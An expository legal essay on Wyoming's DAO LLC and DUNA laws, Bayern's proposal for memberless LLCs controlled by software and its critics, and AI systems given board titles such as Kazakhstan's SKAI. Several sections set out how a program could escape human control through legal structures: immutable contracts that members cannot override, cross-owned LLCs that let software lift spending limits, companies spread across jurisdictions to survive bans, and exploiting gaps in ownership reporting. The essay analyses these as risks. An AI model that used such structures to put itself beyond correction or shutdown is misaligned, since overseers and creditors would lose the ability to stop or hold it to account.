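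The act therefore gave formal control of a company to a program without making clear what was left for the members. In a note on a working draft (Wyoming Legislature, 2020), the bill's drafters had suggested that the committee consider whether anyone could hold a membership interest in an algorithmically managed DAO. The final text required at least one member but defined a membership interest only for member-managed DAOs. It also let only the members of those DAOs dissolve the company by majority vote.

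The main safeguard was that an algorithmically managed DAO could form only if its smart contracts could be updated. But the act did not require a human to hold the power to update them, so a DAO would have met the requirement even if its founders had given the only update key to another program. A DAO had to dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no actions for a year, but a program that traded every day would never have triggered that rule. The Secretary of State could order dissolution only if the DAO no longer had a lawful purpose.

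For about eight months, the law, read literally, allowed a company that no human inside it could stop. There is little sign that legislators intended this, and a court might have intervened under ordinary LLC law, which still applied.

### A human in control

Amendments in force since 9 March 2022 abolished the category of algorithmically managed DAOs. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022), a DAO's members manage it either alone or together with its smart contracts. The DAO's articles must state to what extent its management will be algorithmic, and every smart contract it uses must be changeable.

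A DAO must now dissolve if it is no longer under the control of at least one "natural person", meaning a human being, or if all its members have withdrawn. Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve it on these grounds, and the court must do so if it finds that either applies.

The chapter on DAOs does not define "control". A member who can replace the smart contracts but has not looked at them for ten months has formal control but little practical control. A court would probably accept formal control as enough, because otherwise a company's existence could depend on how closely its members were paying attention. If the member lost her key and nobody else had one, the DAO would have to dissolve, but the process could not start until someone noticed the loss. The organisation would then have to file a statement of intent to dissolve, which may be difficult if nobody controls it.

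### When the code and the articles disagree

A DAO's articles must include a public identifier, such as a blockchain address, for any smart contract directly used to run it. Founders who leave it out have 30 days to supply it before the Secretary of State dissolves the company. The original act required new articles when the contracts changed, and the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) also requires them when the identifier changes.

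The articles prevail if they conflict with the operating agreement, but the smart contract prevails over the articles, except on a few matters such as the DAO's legal status and the identifier. Suppose a DAO's articles require a two-thirds vote to spend more than $100,000, but its programmer mistakenly sets the threshold in the smart contract at half. If a 55% vote then releases $300,000, the vote was sufficient, although members who had read the articles would have thought they could block it.

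The rule is more troubling when the code contains a flaw like The DAO's. It ranks the company's own documents, so it should not protect an outside hacker. But a member who found a way to make the smart contract pay her twice could argue that the code entitled her to the money. The other members could answer that she had broken the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an implied promise not to deprive the other parties of an agreement's benefits.

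By default, members owe only that covenant. They have no fiduciary duty to put the company's interests before their own unless the articles or operating agreement create one. This is sensible for a member with a few tokens but harder to justify for one who holds the keys and makes most of the decisions.

### The nonprofit association

In March 2024, Wyoming's governor signed the second law, which had the support of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, a16z crypto (Fortune, 2024). It created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (Wyoming Legislature, 2024) requires a DUNA to have at least 100 members who have agreed, in writing or through their conduct, to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. The members must choose to come under the act, but do not have to file anything.

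A DUNA can make profits but must use them for its nonprofit purpose, and it cannot pay dividends. It can, however, pay members reasonable compensation for services, including voting, and buy back their membership interests. When it closes, it can distribute its remaining assets to them, unless other laws require the assets to go elsewhere. A DUNA that earned $1 million in fees could not send $10,000 to each member who holds 1% of its tokens. But if its rules allowed buybacks, it could spend that money on its own tokens, which might raise the value of the rest.

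The DUNA is a separate legal entity, so members do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it or help manage it. In the earlier example of a $10 million judgment, the users would normally have collected only the $2 million in the treasury. As with an LLC, members remain liable for their own wrongs.

The DUNA act has no equivalent of the LLC law's rule on human control. A DUNA can make its code "fully immutable" and does not need an administrator, the act's term for someone authorised to carry out tasks for the members.

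### Who has used the two forms

Early interest in the DAO LLC was limited. Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* found that none of the best-known DAOs had registered in Wyoming by July 2022. By May 2025 Wyoming had 472 active DAO LLCs, according to an official quoted in the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025). The official thought uncertainty about a federal law on reporting companies' owners had probably caused a rise in dissolutions at the end of 2024, but registrations had since recovered. The count of 472 does not show how many of these companies exist mostly on paper.

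There is no similar count of DUNAs because they do not have to register. The largest known adopter is Uniswap, the decentralised exchange whose developers were sued in *Risley*. In August 2025, holders of its UNI token voted for a DUNA called DUNI by 41.26 million tokens to about 31, according to Uniswap (2025). They then approved the Uniswap Foundation's proposal, *Establish Uniswap Governance as "DUNI," a Wyoming DUNA* (2025), on the blockchain, where it is recorded as executed. It set aside $16.5 million in tokens for legal defence and tax compliance.

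Nouns DAO, which auctions a digital artwork every day and gives owners one vote per artwork, has also become a DUNA. In Nouns DAO's *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association (DUNA)* (2025), its lawyer told legislators that Mercury Bank had refused it an account because the bank could not verify its legal status without a registration. He asked them to let DUNAs register if they wished.

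Neither the DAO LLC nor the DUNA form settles whether a DAO's tokens are securities. In May 2026, American CryptoFed DAO, a Wyoming DAO LLC, was in litigation with the Secretary of State over this question in the Wyoming Supreme Court while converting to a DUNA, according to its paper *Regulatory Clarity for Intrastate Token Issuance by Wyoming DAOs and DUNAs* (2026).

### Do these laws help claimants?

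The best argument for both forms is that they replace uncertainty with a known legal entity. A court no longer has to decide whether a token holder is a partner, and a claimant can sue the entity by name. If Ooki had been a DAO LLC, the CFTC could have served papers on its registered agent instead of through a chat box. Limited liability may also make members more willing to vote. In *Tané Delegate Platform*, Tané explained that it voted for DUNI because the lack of such protection had, in its view, discouraged people from taking part in governance. Limited liability could therefore reduce the incentive that the Lido ruling gave large investors to buy tokens and stay silent.

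The benefit to claimants is less certain with a DUNA. It need not appoint an agent to receive legal papers or keep a list of members. If it has neither an agent nor an administrator, a claimant can serve the papers on any member, but still has to find one. Members also face some uncertainty. Nouns DAO's lawyer warned that, without registration, claimants could argue that a DUNA was never properly formed. The members might then have to prove in court that at least 100 of them shared a nonprofit purpose, and could be treated as partners if they failed.

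Critics can also point to supporters who stand to gain. Andreessen Horowitz was sued as an alleged partner in Lido, and its crypto business supported an act that would generally shield investors in its position. David Kerr, whom the Uniswap Foundation calls instrumental in writing the act, founded Cowrie, which DUNI paid $75,000 in tokens to serve as its administrator. These interests do not make the law bad, since people who work with DAOs are likely to know what DAOs need, and investors in any LLC get similar protection. A stronger objection is that neither act requires a DAO to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money in exchange for the liability shield.

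Cost is a weaker objection. Most of Uniswap's $16.5 million was a reserve for taxes and lawsuits, and it might have needed that reserve under any legal form. For a small DAO, the 100-member minimum may be a greater obstacle than cost.

### The Marshall Islands and England

The Marshall Islands still allows algorithmically managed DAOs, an option that Wyoming abolished. Under its *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022), as amended in 2023, a smart contract has the power to manage such a DAO unless the DAO's founding documents provide otherwise. The provisions on forming and managing a DAO do not require the code to be changeable.

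The country has stricter identification rules than Wyoming. A DAO must give the registrar the name, address and passport number of anyone who holds at least 25% of its membership interests or voting rights. If nobody holds that much, it must identify whoever has actual responsibility or control. An AI agent has no passport, so a DAO would have to name a human even if software made all its decisions. That person would not automatically be liable for the DAO's debts, but a regulator would know whom to question.

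England has not followed either example. The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024) concluded that there was no current need for a special legal entity. One difficulty was that people use the term "DAO" for very different arrangements. The Commission suggested reviewing whether company law should allow more use of technology in governance, and considering a flexible nonprofit association with limited liability. Such an association could resemble a DUNA but would also be open to organisations that don't use blockchains. That seems the better approach, because a group's use of a blockchain is a poor reason to give its members extra protection.

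### When an AI agent makes the decisions

Wyoming's rules about smart contracts work best when the contract contains the instructions that run the business. Suppose a DAO LLC lends money and lets an AI agent set interest rates and spend from its treasury. The agent's model runs on an ordinary server and sends instructions to a smart contract, which carries them out. The articles must identify the contract but need not identify the model. The members could replace the model without amending the articles, because the contract would stay the same. Anyone could see the payments on the blockchain, but not why the agent had made them.

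Wyoming's act requires that a DAO's smart contracts be changeable, but this helps only if a human can change them in time. Knight Capital's staff could disconnect their trading software but did not know when to do so. The act does not require a DAO to have spending limits, an emergency stop or anyone watching the agent.

A DUNA could leave its members with even less power. The act lets it use "any reasonable algorithmic means" to make decisions about its blockchain technology. An AI agent cannot be a member or an administrator, because the act reserves both roles for people and legal entities, but it does not need either role to control the money. Suppose 100 token holders adopt an unchangeable contract that only an AI agent can operate. They keep the right to vote on the association's policies, as the act's definition of a member requires, but a vote to dismiss the agent would have no effect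 on the contract. The agent could keep spending even if they voted to dissolve the association. A court might hold that this arrangement was not "reasonable", but the act gives it little guidance.

The two acts also do not specify whose knowledge counts if the agent lies to customers, an issue Delaware's draft bill addresses. A customer who had to prove carelessness might have to argue that the members were careless when they voted to adopt the agent, perhaps years earlier.

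Nouns DAO, which had tried out an AI agent in its own governance, asked legislators in 2025 to explicitly permit such agents if human members could override them or revoke their authority. This would rule out the unchangeable contract but would not require anyone to use the override. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), which amended the DUNA law with effect from July 2026, included neither this proposal nor optional registration. The committee responsible for both laws planned to study AI governance in 2026 as a separate topic from DAOs, according to Rothfuss and Singh's *Proposed 2026 Interim Topics for the Select Committee on Blockchain, Financial Technology* (2026). Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers debate how to regulate government use of AI* (2026) reported that the draft AI bill the committee debated that summer was about the government's own use of AI.

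## The company with no members: Bayern's proposal and its critics

Wyoming passed special statutes so that software could help run an organisation, but its DAO LLC must still have a member and a human in control. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that ordinary LLC law already allows software to control a company with no members. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he described a founder who puts a company under a program's control and then leaves it without members. The program is still not a legal person, but it controls one, and through the company it can own property, make contracts and sue.

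### How the founder leaves

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) sets out four steps for creating an LLC with no members. The founder files the papers for the LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. She transfers to the company the machines the program runs on and any rights in its code. Then she withdraws as a member.

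The second step works because an operating agreement is a contract, and contracts often make obligations depend on something outside them, such as a share price or a surveyor's report. An agreement can therefore adopt a system's actions as the company's own, which Bayern, Burri and colleagues call the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). The system need not be intelligent, but a court must be able to check what the system decided. Bayern answers the objection that such an agreement is too vague to enforce by arguing that courts enforce much vaguer ones, and that the founder can make hers as precise as she likes.

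Bayern suggests that some founders would give away a working business for the technical challenge, and others would do it to create a service that charges only what it costs to run. He and his co-authors also imagine the founder of a digital archive who trusts software more than future managers to preserve it.

### The 90-day rule and its equivalents

The last step is the disputed one, because LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members left. Dissolution starts a process called winding up, in which someone pays the company's debts and distributes what is left, so the company does not end at once.

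Several states have adopted the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law from 2006. An LLC dissolves under the act after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Such a gap can arise innocently. Bayern gives the example of a family company whose last surviving parent dies, leaving the children thirty days to decide whether to join.

His argument depends on the 90-day rule being a default that an operating agreement can change. The act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change includes some grounds for dissolution by a court but not the 90-day rule, and an official comment on the 2013 version confirms that the rule is a default. A founder could therefore write an agreement that lets the company continue permanently without members.

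New York and Delaware law are less helpful to Bayern's proposal. In both states an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", unless a successor joins within 180 days in New York or 90 in Delaware, or within another period set by the operating agreement. Bayern (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) read New York's wording as allowing an LLC to exist without members for as long as its agreement provides. But in both statutes the period exists so that the last member's representative can take over or, in Delaware, someone admitted under the agreement. A founder could set the period at 500 years, but a judge might well decide that nobody was looking for a successor.

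Bayern's proposal needs only one favourable state, because American courts follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal affairs, wherever it does business. A founder in New York could therefore use the uniform act by forming her LLC in a state that has adopted it.

### Two companies that own each other

A second version avoids the question whether an LLC can exist without members. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and ties both to the program. She makes B a member of A and A a member of B, then withdraws from both. Each company now has one member, as the statutes require, but no human belongs to either. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the pair a "dyad". He doubts that the memberless version works under the statutes Bayern relies on, but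 he accepts this one.

Corporate law partly guards against such circles. A Delaware corporation's majority-owned subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, because managers could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. The typical LLC statute has no such rule.

Under cross-ownership, the program could remove any spending limit the founder had written into A's operating agreement. An LLC's members can normally amend its agreement, and A's only member is B, which does whatever the program decides. The founder could prevent this by requiring an outsider's consent to amendments, which the uniform act allows, but then a human would again have some power over the company.

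Bayern also shows that human members can be nearly irrelevant. A founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any new decision, and pay twenty of them to vote no every time. The members would have formal control that they could never use. Four people who all supported the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimity. A founder who stayed on as the only member would be different, because she could normally rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits.

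### A vending business without an owner

Bayern's example is a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and stock them. Suppose Dana forms an LLC in a state that has adopted the uniform act, gives it $40,000 in cash and twelve machines worth $50,000, and ties it to a program that chooses products, sets prices and hires people to refill the machines. Her operating agreement excludes the 90-day rule, and she then withdraws as the LLC's only member.

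The program orders $30,000 of snacks on credit. If the company validly exists, it owes the money under an ordinary contract, because section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software form contracts without human review. The company looks like any other small LLC, so the wholesaler may never learn that it has no members unless the wholesaler asks for a personal guarantee and there is nobody to give one.

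Then the cooling fails in one machine. The program keeps selling sandwiches from it, and a customer becomes seriously ill. She can sue the LLC by serving papers on its registered agent. If nobody responds, a court can enter a default judgment, as one did against Ooki DAO. In 2014 Bayern thought software was not yet good enough to respond to a lawsuit, and he later suggested that the founder could retain a lawyer authorized only to defend the company. By 2026 an AI agent could read the papers and hire a lawyer itself.

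The customer would find it harder to prove carelessness, because the company has no managers or employees. She might argue that the LLC itself had a duty to keep its food safe and had no system for noticing a broken refrigerator. She could also sue Dana for releasing a program that ignored temperature readings. Bayern accepts that setting up an LLC would probably not protect Dana from such a claim.

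Suppose the customer wins $150,000 from the LLC, which still has its $90,000 in cash and machines. With the wholesaler's $30,000 bill, the LLC owes $180,000. Ignoring costs, each creditor gets half of what it is owed, so the wholesaler loses $15,000 and the customer $75,000. The LLC has no current owner whom a court could hold liable by piercing the corporate veil, though the customer might argue that Dana had left the company with too little money for its risks.

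The customer could collect by forcing the company into bankruptcy. One creditor can do this if the company has fewer than twelve creditors and owes that creditor a large enough undisputed debt. The court would then appoint a trustee to take over the company's property, so the business would get a human controller only after it had failed. The trustee could easily take the vending machines, but cryptocurrency would be harder because the trustee would need the program's private keys. Bayern suggests that a court could enforce a judgment by having someone break into the system and seize the keys.

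A solvent company would present a different problem, because any surplus left after winding up normally goes to the members, and this company has no members. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that property law can give abandoned property a new owner, but that AI systems able to govern themselves and earn their own money complicate these rules. Dana could avoid the problem by naming a charity in the operating agreement to receive the surplus.

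### Scherer's objections

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, thinks the technique would fail at the last step, when the company loses its last member. By Bayern's account, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018) relies heavily on how the statutes define an LLC. New York defines it as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute has a section on companies that temporarily have no members. The body that writes the uniform acts has also told its drafters since 1953 not to put substantive rules in definitions.

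Scherer's second argument is that every LLC under the uniform act must be managed by members or by managers. But the act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers counts as member-managed by default. Scherer also points out that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that the legislators had humans in mind. This is weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

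Bayern is right that legislators knew an LLC could lack members. The uniform act lets people form "shelf" companies, which have no members until someone wants to use them, and Virginia sets no default time limit for finding the first member. But these provisions show only that an LLC can exist without members for a while. Bayern needs to show that it can do so permanently, because Dana's company is meant never to have an owner again. His best evidence for that is still that the 90-day rule is optional.

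The remaining objection is that judges would reject the result as absurd, whatever the text allowed. Bayern answers by considering how such a case would reach court. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when it is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and go to court. They have suffered no legal wrong, and it is hard to see what a judge should order. Returning the house to the seller would give the seller a profit for no reason. Bayern adds that lawyers once found the one-person company just as strange. The House of Lords accepted one in *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897, although many had believed Parliament never intended to allow it.

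Nobody has lost anything in the house example, but a real case is more likely to come from someone who has, like Dana's customer, who is $75,000 short. She would have little reason to attack the company's existence, since its assets are paying the first half of her claim. She would do better to argue that Dana never really gave up control, or that the company dissolved after 90 days and Dana should be liable for letting it keep trading. A judge who disliked the arrangement could accept either argument and make Dana pay without deciding whether an LLC can exist permanently without members.

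Bayern's last argument is that nobody could stop the technique, because operating agreements are private and a founder could invent a member. This may be true, but it shows only that a prohibition would be hard to enforce. A founder who had to lie about the company's membership would also lose the technique's main attraction, its legality.

### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

European company law is less flexible. German lawyers have debated the "Kein-Mann-GmbH", a limited company with no members, since Max Hachenburg wrote about it in 1915. One can arise by accident, for instance when a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Hachenburg thought such a company could last indefinitely, but the prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. Bayern and colleagues explain that the main objection is that a company without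 members has no body able to make decisions. They think software could make those decisions, but German law also requires the company's directors to be human.

Daniel Häusermann, one of the co-authors, examined Swiss law. Swiss corporations and LLCs must have at least one member and one human in charge, and they cannot meet the member requirement by owning themselves through a subsidiary. Software may make management decisions, but a Swiss court might hold the human directors liable as if they had made those decisions themselves. A foundation is more promising because it never has members, but it needs human trustees, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it permanently. It must also benefit someone, so a foundation that ran a public archive would probably be lawful, while one that existed only to keep a program running might not be.

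In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director. The limited liability partnership (LLP) is more flexible, since it has no board and its two members can both be companies. Those members could agree to let a program determine what the LLP does. Bayern and colleagues also consider what would happen if both members withdrew at the same time. A member who knowingly carries on an LLP's business alone for more than six months becomes personally liable for its debts, but in this case there would be no member left to hold liable. The LLP would still not last long, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. It also could not file valid accounts without members to approve them, so the registrar might eventually strike it off.

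LoPucki surveyed these three countries and five other places outside the United States, including the Cayman Islands, China and India. None of them allowed a company without members, though all let one company be a member of another. He does not think requiring a human director would protect anyone, because firms sell the services of nominee directors, who sign what the client tells them to. The busiest nominees have each held more than 4,000 directorships.

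### Why LoPucki thinks these companies dangerous

Bayern argues that a memberless company adds little risk, because an AI system can already do almost anything through a company with one willing human. LoPucki disagrees, because the human collaborator would refuse to do some things, if only from fear of prison or of what friends would think. A program without a collaborator has no such limits unless someone builds them in. It can also copy itself in minutes and put each copy in charge of a new company, whereas a human criminal has to recruit people and trust them.

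The company also matters because it gives the program an identity. A program that extorted bitcoin from its victims could not easily rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier in its own name. It could do these things through an LLC that looked like any other small business. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage.

He also thinks the arrangement would appeal to founders as a way to avoid liability. A founder might tell a program to maximise profit, give it control and let it choose the methods. If the program later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder had intended it. The founder could still be sued for negligence, but that is a much smaller threat than prison.

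LoPucki's argument is stronger for online businesses than for Dana's, because her machines stand on particular streets, where local authorities can seize them. The argument is also stronger for a program that sets out to break the law than for one that makes mistakes, since the rules on negligence, dissolution and bankruptcy were made for companies that can at least be found and sued.

### Competition between jurisdictions

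Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily ban companies without human controllers, but LoPucki thinks competition between governments would defeat such a ban. A company can usually do business in one place while remaining subject to the company law of the place where it incorporated. Governments earn money from incorporations and compete for them by regulating less. Corporate fees and taxes supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004.

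LoPucki formed a company in Delaware to find out what the state would accept. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, but he concluded from the statute that a corporation need not have directors. The certificate of his BA 230 Corporation stated that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware registered the corporation. He later filed its annual report without naming a director, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed the company as in good standing.

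If one state did impose a ban, a program could move its company elsewhere or prepare by forming several. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of adopting a ban. A program with a company in each could expect one to survive. (If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65%. Countries that coordinated their laws would leave it worse odds.)

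Wyoming's experience partly contradicts LoPucki. The state was trying to attract DAOs, yet within a year it abolished its algorithmically managed LLC and required a human in control. But the Marshall Islands kept a similar option, so founders could still form such a company there. LoPucki also concedes that a government can regulate foreign companies that have property or operations on its territory, though he says governments mostly choose not to. A state could therefore require any company operating vending machines there to have a human in control, wherever the company was formed.

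### Who is behind the company

A ban would also require officials to know which companies had no human controllers. LoPucki's second reason for pessimism is that American states did not ask companies who controlled them. Delaware's records named the person who filed the papers, a registered agent and perhaps an officer or director, none of whom had to know who ultimately owned the company. He cites a study in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

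As a remedy, LoPucki discusses requiring every company to report its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. A memberless company would then have to report that it had none or name someone falsely. Investigators could question the person named, and in ordinary criminal cases such "front men" usually confess. But when he wrote, versions of a bill to require reporting had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and one forecast had given an earlier version a 1% chance of passing.

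Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021. From January 2024, most small American companies had to report anyone who owned at least 25% of them or exercised substantial control. Dana's company would have had no obvious person to name. Then, in March 2025, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to report. Under that rule, neither Dana's LLC nor a pair of American LLCs that own each other has to report anyone.

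LoPucki was wrong about Congress, but the 2025 rule has produced the result he predicted. The exemption even favours the technique he feared, because an American LLC now offers better concealment than a foreign one. Restoring the reports would help, but companies would supply the information themselves, so a founder could still name a false owner until somebody checked.

### A company as something to sue

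Gervais and Nay reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, a 2023 essay in the journal *Science*. They argued that putting AI systems inside legal entities could reduce harm by giving people a definite target for legal action. They also argued that developers should train AI agents to follow the law. The zero-member LLC showed that the framework already existed, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *New analysis in Science explores artificial intelligence and interspecific law* repeats this point.

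For Dana's customer, an LLC with $90,000 is better than a program with no legal form and an unknown location. But a company is worth suing only if it has assets or insurance, and LLC law generally requires neither. Bayern's 2014 essay sketches a bargain that might help. A state would let these companies exist permanently if each paid an annual fee, maintained an electronic address for legal papers and satisfied judgments against it. The last condition would deter a program that valued its company's survival, but would do little against one that could quickly form a replacement. The state would therefore also need to require insurance or a deposit before the company began trading.

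No court is known to have ruled on an LLC that has no members and follows a program. In 2017, Bayern and his co-authors knew of no litigation over the British versions either. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a clinic that considered whether an AI system could serve as the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold an interest in it. An AI system is not a person and so should not qualify as a member, but an LLC that it controlled could. LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation is the nearest thing to a practical test, but it shows only what a registry will file. A registry does not normally see an LLC's operating agreement or decide whether it is valid.

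## AI in the boardroom, and laws that keep it out

In Bayern's scheme, software would run a company without holding office. Several businesses have instead announced an AI system as a director or chief executive while people kept running the company. Most of these titles carried no legal power. The exception is a state-owned fund in Kazakhstan, which gave its system a vote that the country's company law does not appear to allow. A bill in Ohio would ban such appointments, and many countries already require directors to be human.

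### Titles without power

The earliest well-known case is VITAL, a program that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures used to assess life science companies. In May 2014, the firm announced that VITAL had joined its board. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) calls it the sixth member, and Fergana News reports that it could vote on investments. Both accounts probably rely on the firm's own publicity. Hong Kong law lets a private company appoint another company as a director if it also has a human director, but VITAL was neither a company nor a human. The directors could still have agreed to invest only when VITAL approved, but they could have dropped that agreement at their next meeting.

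NetDragon, a games developer listed in Hong Kong, appointed a virtual woman called Tang Yu as its "rotating CEO" in September 2022. A chief executive need not be a director, so the title did not give Tang Yu a vote on the board. According to *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed firm* (Cheng, 2022), NetDragon's AI systems handled 90% of its reviews of leave requests and completed about 1,300 rewards and penalties for staff. These tasks had some influence on people's working lives, but they were administrative. The head of the project said that Tang Yu still needed a long period of data collection before it could make decisions independently. NetDragon (2024) later described Tang Yu as an "AI analyst" in an announcement.

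International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment group in Abu Dhabi, chose a more accurate title when it made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer in February 2024 (Abu Dhabi Media Office). An observer attends meetings and may offer advice but has none of a director's powers or duties. Aiden attended its first meeting that May. A company announcement on Zawya describes a later version that advised the board on rising tax and finance costs in early 2025. Nearly everything known about this advice comes from IHC, so it is hard to tell how much the directors relied on it. Kole calls Aiden a board member, which shows how easily publicity can lead people to mistake an adviser for a director.

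### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

On 26 September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund it wholly owns. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as an independent member with voting rights. Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that it could vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses the board's decisions since 2008. It attended six of seven meetings in 2025, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report. The fund's website still listed it as a member in August 2026.

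Unlike the other three systems, SKAI was therefore elected by the body that appoints directors. But article 54 of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies* allows only individuals to be directors and forbids them to transfer their functions to anyone else. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that its board is governed by a separate statute, under which the board consists of the people its shareholder elects. Ospanov (2025) replies in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that this provision determines who elects the directors, not who is eligible. He has the better argument, because the fund's statute applies the general company law wherever it has no different rule.

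The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting, in which directors send in ballots. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so a person presumably has to sign for it, and a court might treat that as a forbidden transfer of a director's functions.

This would matter most in a close vote. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members. Suppose they split three to three over selling a stake in a mining company, and SKAI votes for the sale. The sale passes by four votes to three, but if SKAI's vote is invalid, the result is a tie. A director who voted against the sale could ask a court to cancel it if the board had broken the required procedure. A shareholder can bring a similar challenge, but the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. The risk therefore comes mainly from dissenting directors or a future government. Ospanov advises investors who deal with the fund to get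 a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision.

The fund's annual report suggests a more modest role for SKAI than its announcement did. The report describes AI as processing information and preparing recommendations, and it profiles the board's seven human members but not SKAI. "Independent" is the least convincing part of SKAI's title. An independent director is supposed to check the managers, but SKAI runs on a computer belonging to one of the fund's companies, and people have to configure it and choose its documents. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that outsiders would never know how those people worded its instructions.

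### The rule that directors must be human

Under section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, each director "shall be a natural person", as *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation* quotes it. German stock corporations have two boards, one that manages the company and one that appoints and monitors the managers. Sections 76 and 100 of the Stock Corporation Act require every member of both boards to be a human being with full legal capacity.

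The UK's Companies Act 2006 is looser, because section 155 requires only one human director and the others can be companies. An AI system cannot be a director, but a company that does whatever an AI system decides could sit on the board beside a human. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, with room for exceptions, but governments had not brought it into force a decade later.

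The rule that directors must be human gives courts a person to hold to a director's duties. A judge can ban a human director from running companies or make them repay money. But the rule does not limit how much directors rely on software.

### Delegating to software and overseeing it

Under section 141(a), managers can run a Delaware corporation under the board's direction, so they can use software to set prices or order stock. The directors must make a few decisions themselves, such as approving a merger agreement or declaring a dividend, though they can ask an AI system for advice.

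Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts. The experts must be persons, so the section does not clearly cover advice from an AI system. Directors would be safer if an officer who understood the system presented its advice and answered their questions.

Directors who accept advice without questioning it can breach their duty of care. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors were grossly negligent. The state then changed its law to let a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies adopted such a clause.

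A company's charter cannot excuse its directors' bad faith, which includes making no attempt to oversee the company. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim against the directors proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) because the board had allegedly set up no system for monitoring food safety. A board that handed food safety to an AI system and never asked how it was performing could face the same claim. But if the system sent the board a reassuring report every month, the directors would be much harder to sue, because the law requires only a good-faith effort at oversight, even if that effort fails. Any damages would go to the company, not to the people who fell ill.

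English and German courts expect more active checking. After a trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank, the High Court held in 1999 that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it and understand the business well enough to do so. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that directors may rely on expert advice only if they choose a qualified, independent adviser, supply all the relevant facts and check that the answer is plausible. Directors could check the plausibility of an AI system's answer without knowing how the system works, for instance by comparing its past forecasts with what happened.

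In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), the law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller distinguished software that assists human managers from software that could one day run a company by itself. They thought the second kind would require the law to pay more attention to the goals people give the software. A company can move from using the first kind to using the second without anyone deciding that it should.

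### A board that always agrees

Suppose a food storage company has five directors and an AI system that prepares their meetings. In one year, the system makes 200 recommendations, and the directors approve them all, spending about six minutes on each. One recommendation is to cancel the contract for a backup generator, which saves $180,000 a year. The system's summary leaves out a series of recent power cuts because nobody told the system about them. Four months later, the power fails and $2 million of customers' food spoils.

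The directors had formal control throughout, since any three of them could have rejected the recommendation. In practice, the system determined what they discussed, read and decided. The company would probably have to compensate its customers. If the company's charter exempts directors from liability for carelessness, they would pay nothing unless someone proved bad faith.

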